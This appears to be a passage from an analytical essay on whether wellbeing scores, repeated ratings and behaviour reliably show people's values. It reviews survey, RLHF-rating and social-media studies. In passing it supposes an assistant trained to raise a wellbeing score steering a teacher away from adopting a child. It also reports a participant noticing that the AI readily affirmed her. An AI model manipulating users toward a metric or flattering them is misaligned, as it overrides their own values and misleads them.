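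The Australian study itself, *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016), instead reports "robust evidence" that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions can be right, because with 90,000 answers even a tiny effect can be statistically solid. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese study with a similar result. Nearly 30,000 people interviewed between 2010 and 2018 reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict their answers, so the link is probably more than a coincidence of season and region. The weather seems to affect reported life satisfaction a little, but far less than the Illinois students' answers implied.

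Schwarz objected, fairly, that the 1983 experiments were about people misreading their moods, and that the large weather studies never measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the weather results do not refute the underlying theory. Experiments that manipulate mood directly are a better test of it. Stevie Yap and colleagues ran nine of them for *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (2017) and generally found small or inconsistent effects on life satisfaction. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put most participants into a good or bad mood, but the participants' reports about their work, health and personality barely changed.

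Job satisfaction and support from co-workers were possible exceptions in that last study, though with so many questions tested, these may be flukes. They are still relevant because an opinion of one's job or colleagues is closer to an opinion of an assistant than a report of one's health is. The term m in the score equation is probably small for ordinary moods that people bring to a questionnaire. None of the weather studies measured how large m is when the assistant has said something kind a few seconds before the user rates it.

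### Whether the numbers are really numbers

Even if a person's ratings are perfectly consistent, they don't show how much wellbeing separates a 6 from an 8. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make this point in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). The answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" have an order, but the size of the steps between them isn't fixed. Researchers who code the answers as 1, 2 and 3 and average them assume that the steps are equal.

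Consider two schools with ten teachers each:

| School | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, coded 1, 2, 3 | Average, coded 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| South | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

North's teachers are happier on average under the usual coding. If the step up to "very happy" counts for more than the step up to "pretty happy", South's average is higher, although no teacher has changed her answer. The median teacher is happier at North under either coding, so comparing medians avoids this problem, but it ignores how happy South's four happiest teachers are.

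Bond and Lang argue that one school can have both fewer unhappy teachers and more very happy ones than another without its teachers being happier on average, because each answer covers a range of feelings. The first school's "very happy" teachers might only just qualify, while the second's are ecstatic. In the standard statistical model, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, they show that some relabelling of the scale will reverse the ranking unless the two groups are exactly equally spread out. They also reversed the standard result in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using relabellings they considered plausible.

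The main evidence for taking wellbeing ratings at face value is that they predict what people do next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used decades of annual surveys of the same people in Britain, Germany and Australia, with about 700,000 observations in all. They checked whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the next. The less satisfied people were in one of these areas, the more likely the corresponding event was, and this held for all four areas in all three countries.

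Kaiser and Oswald also compared the predictive power of one satisfaction score with that of a set of facts including income, education, employment and marital status. The single score did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though most of the margins were small. For German house moves, for instance, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. The score did worse for hospital stays in Britain and Australia, perhaps because few people go into hospital out of dissatisfaction with their health. The analysis adjusted for each person's own average, so it shows that people became more likely to leave when they were less satisfied than usual. That makes it a closer parallel to the teacher's monthly ratings than a comparison between different people would be.

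The relationship was also close to a straight line, with each point of satisfaction lowering the chance of leaving by a broadly similar amount. This would show that the steps on the scale are equal only if equal steps in feeling produce equal changes in the chance of leaving, and nobody can check that without already having a measure of the feeling. Kaiser and Oswald's own model needs only the weaker assumption that people become less likely to leave as they become more satisfied, which any relabelling of the scale would preserve.

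The nearly straight line therefore doesn't disprove Bond and Lang's argument, but it does make some of their relabellings seem less plausible. Ranking South above North requires treating the top step as unusually large. In Kaiser and Oswald's data, the line curved slightly the other way, with steps near the top of the scale predicting smaller changes in behaviour than steps near the bottom.

### Different people's scales

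Two people who feel the same may still choose different numbers on a wellbeing scale. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues measured this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023) by giving about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If one person answers 5 and another 8, the gap reflects how they use the scale. These differences were large. Some people gave higher numbers across all sorts of questions, while other differences were specific to one aspect of wellbeing. Correcting for the general tendency changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others.

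In the score equation, these are differences in a and b. They also varied with people's demographics, so a larger sample does not remove them. For example, if older users are more lenient, a company's average rating will rise as its customers get older, even if the company improves nothing.

Following one person over time gets round part of the problem. If the teacher's a and b stay the same, subtracting her March rating from her April rating gives

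S₂ − S₁ = b(J₂ − J₁) + (m₂ − m₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Her general leniency no longer affects the comparison. The size of her steps, b, still affects how big the change looks, but not whether it is a rise or a fall. This holds only if she used the scale the same way in March and April.

### Response shift

People sometimes change the standards by which they rate themselves. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed participants' standards, presumably by teaching them to notice dogmatism in themselves. They proposed adding a "then-test", in which people who have finished a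 course rate how they were before it. People make this rating and the rating of how they are now from the same point of view, so the difference between the two should be a better measure of the course's effect.

Health researchers adopted the idea because seriously ill patients often report a better quality of life than their condition would suggest. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the values questionnaire) set out the definition that most later work draws on. As *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* summarises it, the meaning of a person's self-assessment can change in three ways:

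| Form | What changes | Term in the score equation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard for giving a particular number | a, or b if the steps change size |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part of the thing matters | J |
| Reconceptualisation | What the person counts as part of the thing | J |

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates recalibration with a patient called Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. His clinician is pleased but puzzled, because Bill still complains of discomfort. Looking at both scores, Bill decides that he should have rated the earlier pain 6. By his present standard, his pain has fallen by only one point, and the other two points came from a change in that standard. Bill's re-rating is a simple then-test and has that method's weakness, because he may have forgotten how bad the pain was.

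Reprioritisation works differently. Suppose the teacher's judgment, J, combines how good the assistant's email drafts are, which she scores at 4, and how well it protects her evenings, which she scores at 9. In March the drafts carry 70% of the weight, and by the following March they carry only 30%:

first year: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5

second year: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5

The assistant has done nothing new, and the teacher scores each part of its work as before, but what matters most to her has changed. A health researcher testing whether a treatment helped would regard this change as a distortion to remove. For someone studying the teacher's values, it may be the most important thing in the data, since a lasting change of this kind is a change in her values. Reconceptualisation can also be a change in values. If she starts to count the effect on her pupils when she judges the assistant,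 her idea of good service has broadened, probably for a reason she cares about.

Patients' own accounts suggest that such changes are real. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used interviews and other qualitative methods, found evidence of all three forms. Patients recalibrated, for example, by comparing themselves with people in poorer health, and they reprioritised when illness or its treatment forced them to change their goals. Reconceptualisation often appeared with reprioritisation, so the two may be hard to separate even in interviews.

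Reprioritisation and recalibration are even harder to tell apart from numerical ratings. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that what looks like reprioritisation in a statistical model may be recalibration that affects some items more than others, and vice versa. If the teacher still gave the drafts 70% of the weight but had become easier to please, and now scored the same drafts at 7, her overall judgment would be 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.6. From the overall rating alone, a researcher could hardly distinguish this from the 7.5 she reached by changing her priorities. The same statistical approach also assumes that most people in the sample have shifted in the same direction, which is a strong assumption for users with different lives.

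A more direct approach is to ask people how they arrived at their answers. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* describes a model for this by Bruce Rapkin and Carolyn Schwartz, which covers what the person took the question to be about, which experiences came to mind, what standard she compared them with, and how she combined them. A change in her standard would suggest recalibration, and a change in how she chose or combined experiences would suggest reprioritisation. The teacher may not know exactly how she reached her 8, but she can probably say whether she was thinking about her emails or her evenings. Researchers can also use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional cases that people rate each time they take the survey.

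### From wellbeing to values

The retests, the mood experiments and the link with later behaviour are good evidence that wellbeing scores contain information about wellbeing. Using the scores as evidence of values requires the further assumption that people value things only so far as those things make them feel better or more satisfied. Many people clearly value things for other reasons. They look after dying parents, train for marathons they will not enjoy and stay in exhausting jobs because they think the work matters, often knowing that their wellbeing will suffer. When economists ask people which option would make them happier and which they would choose, people usually, but not always, name the same option.

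Kaiser and Oswald found that dissatisfaction made people more likely to leave a job, but only about one in ten respondents changed jobs in a given year. Presumably many of those who stayed were not especially content. Some lacked a better option, and others had reasons for staying that a satisfaction score would not measure.

The neighbour's baby lowered the teacher's WHO-5 score, and adopting a child could easily lower it too. An assistant trained to raise that score would therefore have a reason to discourage her from adopting. The two drops would look the same in the data, even though she would have chosen only the second and might gladly choose it again.

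## Studies that ask the same people again

Developers who collect human ratings of AI output usually ask for each rating once. Suppose the teacher rates one of the assistant's email drafts 8 on Monday and, seeing it again on Thursday, gives it 5. Her values may have changed, though three days is a short time for that. She may have been nearly undecided on both days. Or she may have sent the email on Tuesday and received a furious reply from a parent. A company that wants to learn her values should use the newer rating if her values changed, average the two if she was undecided, and treat the parent's reply as new information about the draft.

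### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the extra years of life a transplant would bring. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions, typically about two days apart. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

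Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' sides so that people would not recognise them. For each repeated choice, they calculated

response stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer / times the choice appeared

Someone who saw a choice ten times and picked the same patient eight times has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. This is much steadier than tossing a coin, which would give an average stability of about 0.62 over ten showings because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

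Two of the six choices were easy, with seven facts favouring one patient and one favouring the other. In the other four, the facts were evenly balanced, and people's answers were less stable. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each choice was for each person. They used the person's other answers to work out how much weight that person gave each fact, then added up the weighted differences between the two patients. A total closer to zero meant a harder choice, and people's answers were less stable on harder choices.

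Random noise would produce this pattern too, although Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that the instability is more than noise. Under the formula that reward models use, a lead of 2 makes the choice fairly predictable, but a patient with a lead of 0.2 has only a 55% chance of being chosen. A person with fixed values and a constant amount of noise would therefore switch often on close calls and rarely on easy ones.

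A better test is whether people's decision rules changed. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers, had the models predict 10,000 random choices, and compared the predictions from different sessions:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from two sessions match on 85% of choices and chance would give 50%, the stability is 0.7. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise would not explain, so some people probably changed how they decided. But the effect was weak, with a correlation of −0.12, and sessions further apart also tended to have more practice between them. A person who answers erratically will also produce erratic models, because 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights. The two kinds of stability had a correlation of 0.65.

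Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on each measure. The 147 who were stable on both relied more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. The researchers say that choices alone are not enough to tell whether these people had worked out what they cared about or had grown tired and taken a shortcut.

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the stable group. With GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a person picks patient A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong the other 20%. But for models trained on three of the first four sessions, this group's error rate also rose as the training answers got older,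 which again suggests some real change.

People who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced their decisions, ranked the facts and explained their strategy in writing. The people whose answers were most stable gave scores that differed most from the weights inferred from their choices. They said that many facts mattered, but their choices seemed to depend on a few. The difference between groups was borderline (p = .05) and did not appear in the rankings or the written explanations. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who answer consistently know how they decide. The scores and the inferred weights may also both be right, since a fact can matter to someone without often deciding a choice.

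### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some answers vary because the person has no view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common in the ratings developers use to train AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

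Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a public collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, and in each one the same person scored the same reply more than once:

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
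| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a user's statement about insurrection |

In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had scored each exchange separately. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the exchanges were identical. The researchers read these 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

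Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends heavily on their own view of what a person could care about. For instance, they classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. That seems reasonable, but someone with no opinion about a greeting may have firm opinions about honesty.

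In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's scores for seven pairs of similar requests. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). This overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers considered one request worse than the other in four of the pairs. By their more detailed classification, people had scored the worse request higher, as they should, in about 100 of the 240. The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a fairer test, and scores for those differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons.

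Even some of those pairs may not have been equivalent. Two wordings of a request about defeating a reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65. Most of the scores moved in the same direction, so people may have seen a real difference in meaning. Two wordings of a question about security research averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences cancelled out across people, which is consistent with noise.

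Ghafouri and colleagues also found that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's summary describes this gap as a 13-point shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

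Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it will not average out. That may be right, but the scale could produce part of the pattern. Someone who scores nearly every request 100 will look both strict and consistent, whether or not she reads them. Filtering for consistency could therefore make the labels stricter without making them more accurate. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves models trained on the labels.

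### Weak preferences

Variable answers can still express a preference. If a person picks reply A over reply B 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from considerations she cares about, such as wanting a reply to be both tactful and frank. They object that this way of modelling choices does not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on wording and order.

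The arithmetic favours some patience with inconsistent people. If someone chooses A with probability p each time, independently, the chance that two of her answers match is

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.75, the chance that the two answers match is 62.5%, so a person with a real and lasting preference would still contradict herself more than a third of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same replies again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), which corresponds to a p of about 0.8. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

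That is what one would expect if weak preferences are real but repeat less reliably. The evidence is thin, though, because the 59% is 17 matches out of 29, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices, so the test is cleaner but does not measure how well a model handles mild preferences.

People are more consistent in some other kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale. When they were shown the same pair later in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Unlike someone judging similarity, a person choosing which reply she would rather receive also has to decide what matters to her, and she may decide differently each time.

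### Rating a reply after using it

A person may also change a rating because she has learned whether the reply was any good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to record such changes. After a conversation about a practical topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts the user for a first set of ratings on a five-point scale. If she later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the old exchange and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently.

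Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second set of ratings, after 44 hours on average. Homework accounted for 69% of what it captured. The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least this large if nothing but chance were at work:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
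| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Only the fall in trust passes the usual threshold of .05. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

The p-value for clarity, .068, is what the standard approximation gives when just four people change, all in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably compared one average per person, which is a sensible way to handle many ratings from the same people. But it suggests that about four of the eight participants produced all 29 falls. That is weaker evidence of a real change than 29 falls and no rises in independent ratings, which would be overwhelming.

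The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described to her. She lowered her opinion of the answer after a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another participant read several research papers after discussing a school project, and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Neither seems to have changed what they wanted from the assistant. Their judgment (J in the score equation) changed because they had learned more about what the assistant did. Later ratings like these are probably better evidence about the reply, but a company would be wrong to treat them as evidence that the user's values changed.

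### The effect of being asked

Using the replies may have contributed little to the fall in trust. BITE had no comparison group of people who rated a reply again without learning anything new about it. Asking people whether they would change a rating may itself encourage them to change it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also mention hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out believe they should have seen it coming.

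One participant said the repeated surveys made her notice how readily the AI affirmed what she told it, and she decided not to take its praise too seriously. This may have made her a better judge of the assistant, but her later ratings are a poor guide to those of ordinary users, who do not have a researcher regularly asking how much they trust each reply.

The kidney study may have had a similar effect. People who made 300 choices about transplants, probably for the first time, could have formed their preferences as they chose. Repetition can also make people look steadier than they are, if they remember an earlier answer and give it again. Keswani and colleagues reduced that risk by shuffling the facts, but it is harder to avoid when a user rates the same assistant every month.

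The same could happen to the teacher. The monthly question about what matters to her might lead her to think seriously, for the first time, about how much of her evening she spends on email. By June she might then give lower ratings to an assistant that has not changed.

### Agreeing with an AI's portrait of one's values

An assistant could infer people's values from conversation and ask whether it got them right, instead of asking people about their values again. *AI and My Values* tested this with 20 people, most of them in their early twenties. They chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day over 24 days on average, sending about 159 messages each. Day's instructions did not mention values. Participants then completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and a language model filled in the same questionnaire for them using only the chats.

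The model's answers matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Picking answers at random would give 17% and 44%. Across the 19 values, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

Part of that agreement probably reflects what young, educated people have in common. On valuing independent thought, 75% of the model's answers were within one point, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most participants presumably rated this value highly, so the model could come close without any information about them as individuals. Chance-corrected agreement averaged about 0.25 across all 19 values and was highest for humility, at 0.48.

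Participants also saw two unlabelled charts, one drawn from their questionnaire and one from the model's answers, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen of the 20 chose the questionnaire chart. This was a fairly clean test because they chose before reading the model's reasoning.

When participants did read the model's reasoning, some changed their minds. One had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model gave 2 because the subject had never come up, and he came to agree that he just didn't think about it. But a person can care about his country's stability without mentioning it to a chatbot, so he may have been talked out of a value he held. Another participant realised from the model's explanations that he had misunderstood some of the questions, so the model probably helped him answer more accurately. Both men ended up agreeing with the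 model, so agreement alone does not show whether a revised answer is more accurate.

A person's agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the portrait is accurate, at least once she has read the case for it. Suppose half of an assistant's portraits are accurate, and people accept 90% of the accurate ones. If they accept only 20% of the inaccurate ones, a portrait they accept has an 82% chance of being accurate. If persuasive explanations lead them to accept 60% of the inaccurate ones, that chance is only 60%.

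People can reject a portrait that is badly wrong. In another part of the study, participants rated how much AI-written answers to personal questions sounded like them. Answers in their own persona averaged 4.8 out of 6, and answers from an opposite persona averaged 2.3. But most inaccurate portraits would be closer to the truth than a deliberate opposite, and harder to spot. The ratings also combined content and style, so a familiar tone could have made up for a slightly wrong opinion.

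The questionnaire is a better check because participants completed it before seeing the portrait, but it has its own distortions. The man who changed his mind about national stability suggested that people sometimes answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves. If so, the model could occasionally be right about a value when the questionnaire is wrong. To show that, researchers would need independent evidence, such as what he does when acting on the value would require a sacrifice.

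## Comparisons of what people say with what they do

Economists have traditionally trusted what people give up for something more than what they say about it. A teacher gives up nothing when she submits a rating, so if she says she values blunt criticism of her lesson plans, she may only be describing the teacher she would like to be. If she pays extra for an assistant that criticises her work, or spends a free evening acting on its comments, she has a reason to be sure that she wants the criticism. Researchers can also record many of her choices without asking her anything, which avoids prompting her to rethink her answer.

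But people often do things for reasons that have little to do with their values. Late at night, the teacher may impulsively ask for a kinder version of some feedback, or she may just open the assistant out of habit. She may not know that it missed a mistake in her worksheet, or that another assistant would have caught it. If her school pays for only one assistant, her daily use of it mostly shows that she has work to do. Some economists accept much of this. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, note that self-reports may be the better guide when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts people's choices.

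A gap between what people say and what they do does not show which is mistaken. A teacher who asks for blunt criticism but accepts only flattery may value candour and give in to weakness in the moment. She may want reassurance and ask for bluntness because she thinks a good teacher should. Or she may want criticism on Saturday, when she has time to rewrite the lesson, and reassurance on Sunday night, in which case both her words and her conduct are accurate. A company that always trusts her conduct, or always trusts her words, has assumed what it was trying to find out.

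### Two selves sharing one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A well-meaning host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but this would make things worse if the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

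Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item triggers the impulsive self, and the user continues to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and she gives up W, the value of what she could have done with the time. After each item, her interest continues with probability q.

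Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. Adding the two stretches together gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, so that she wants to see five items. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down:

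| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

Her use doubles, but she no longer benefits from it. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so the reflective self stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". A platform that measured only how long people stayed would see steady success until they suddenly left.

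The platform could also have reached eight items with content that held her interest longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, she views eight items and gains 8 instead of 2. The average length of her visits is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot use it to tell which kind of improvement it has made. Content that is hard to put down isn't always bad for her. If more gripping items were also more valuable, with v equal to 2 + 0.8p, her benefit would rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 1/2, and then begin to fall.

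The platform in the model is designed only to benefit its users, so none of this depends on greed. The argument depends instead on treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt that view but don't argue for it, and it faces Pettigrew's question about why a higher-order wish should take precedence. The model also assumes that the reflective self alone decides whether to open the app. If that were right, return visits would be better evidence than long ones, since they would at least show that the user expected to gain something.

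### Use that people try to prevent

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for this kind of conflict in about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately.

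Nobody paid participants to use the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted them. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People do not normally pay to have fewer options, so this is good evidence that many of them meant it when they said they used their phones too much. Because setting a limit is itself an action, the conflict is between two things people do, setting limits in advance and scrolling in the moment, rather than between what they say and what they do.

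The experiment shows that some people act on their complaints about overuse, but it doesn't settle whether the limit or the scrolling better reflects what a person values. The size of the effect is less certain, because the surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

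In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So people's current use depends partly on their past use. This is a problem for the idea that return visits reveal a considered preference, since people may open an app out of habit.

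The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate is less secure than the 22 minutes they observed directly, because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to incentives. The effect also varies widely between people, so a company that discounted everyone's use by a third would be wrong about most of its users. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, attributes less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

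Wellbeing scores would have shown little of this. The overall index rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to cut down and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 among those who could set limits. The improvement came mainly from better concentration, and happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

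Twitter's ranking of posts shows a similar conflict, though only for some content. The company's algorithm selected tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, sharing and lingering, and the company had found in its own tests that this made people spend more time on the site. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to collect, with the consent of 806 users, the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

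Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier, and users felt angrier after reading them. This fits the two-selves model fairly well, because an infuriating post can hold a reader's attention without being something she would ask for. For content in general, however, people's engagement did not conflict with what they said they wanted.

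Milli and colleagues then tried ranking the same tweets by users' answers. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool may partly explain this, since there were only about twenty tweets per user and the algorithm had picked half of them. Still, considered answers may not correct for impulsive clicks, because people can also favour their own side on reflection.

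### Choosing something other than happiness

The two-selves model explains a gap between words and conduct as a failure of self-control. People may also knowingly choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin and colleagues looked for such choices among 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One question offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. In most versions of the survey, people said which job they would choose, and also said which would give them a happier life or answered a similar question about wellbeing.

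Across all the questions, the two answers matched 83% of the time. The mismatches were not random, as the students' answers show:

| Choice between | Same option for both | First happier, would choose second | Second happier, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Visiting family and saving money | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Following an interest and a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |
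| An apple and an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The table leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness. In all seven situations that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Careless answers would have produced mismatches in both directions, as the fruit question roughly did.

Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice. It explained 38% of the variation in students' answers, and adding 11 other considerations, such as family happiness and health, raised this only to 41%. For the question about careers, however, the extra considerations raised the figure from 24% to 37%. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status contributed most overall. Wellbeing therefore seems to be a reasonable stand-in for preference when someone is choosing fruit, but a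 poorer one when she is choosing a career, where her values are likely to matter more.

When the researchers asked the students whether any of these mismatched answers had been a mistake, only 7% said yes, though 23% thought they might regret them. The researchers also asked some people what they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from what they expected to choose. Temptation probably played a part in some of those cases, but the other considerations still mattered when the analysis excluded those cases.

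The study has a large limitation as a check on what people say, because participants only said what they would choose and nobody actually took the job with less sleep. Asking the same people both questions also seems to have exaggerated the difference, perhaps because they assumed that two questions called for two different answers. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap was about two thirds as large.

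In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave the site for four weeks, using a procedure that gave people a reason to answer honestly. After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the average American user, the median price was $100 and the mean was $180. They then took the 61% who had asked for less than $102, paid a random group of them to leave, and compared that group with the rest.

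Leaving freed about an hour a day and raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be about 0.14 points on a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. People had demanded a substantial sum to leave, but about 80% of those who left later agreed that it had been good for them.

Not knowing what life without Facebook would be like seems to explain some of the gap, but not most of it. If it explained the whole gap, four weeks away should have greatly reduced the price people asked to stay away for another four, but that price fell by at most 14%. People may also value things about Facebook that a wellbeing index doesn't measure. For example, those who left knew less about the news. Each person also named a price for leaving while her friends stayed, which could be high even if she would be happy for everyone to leave together.

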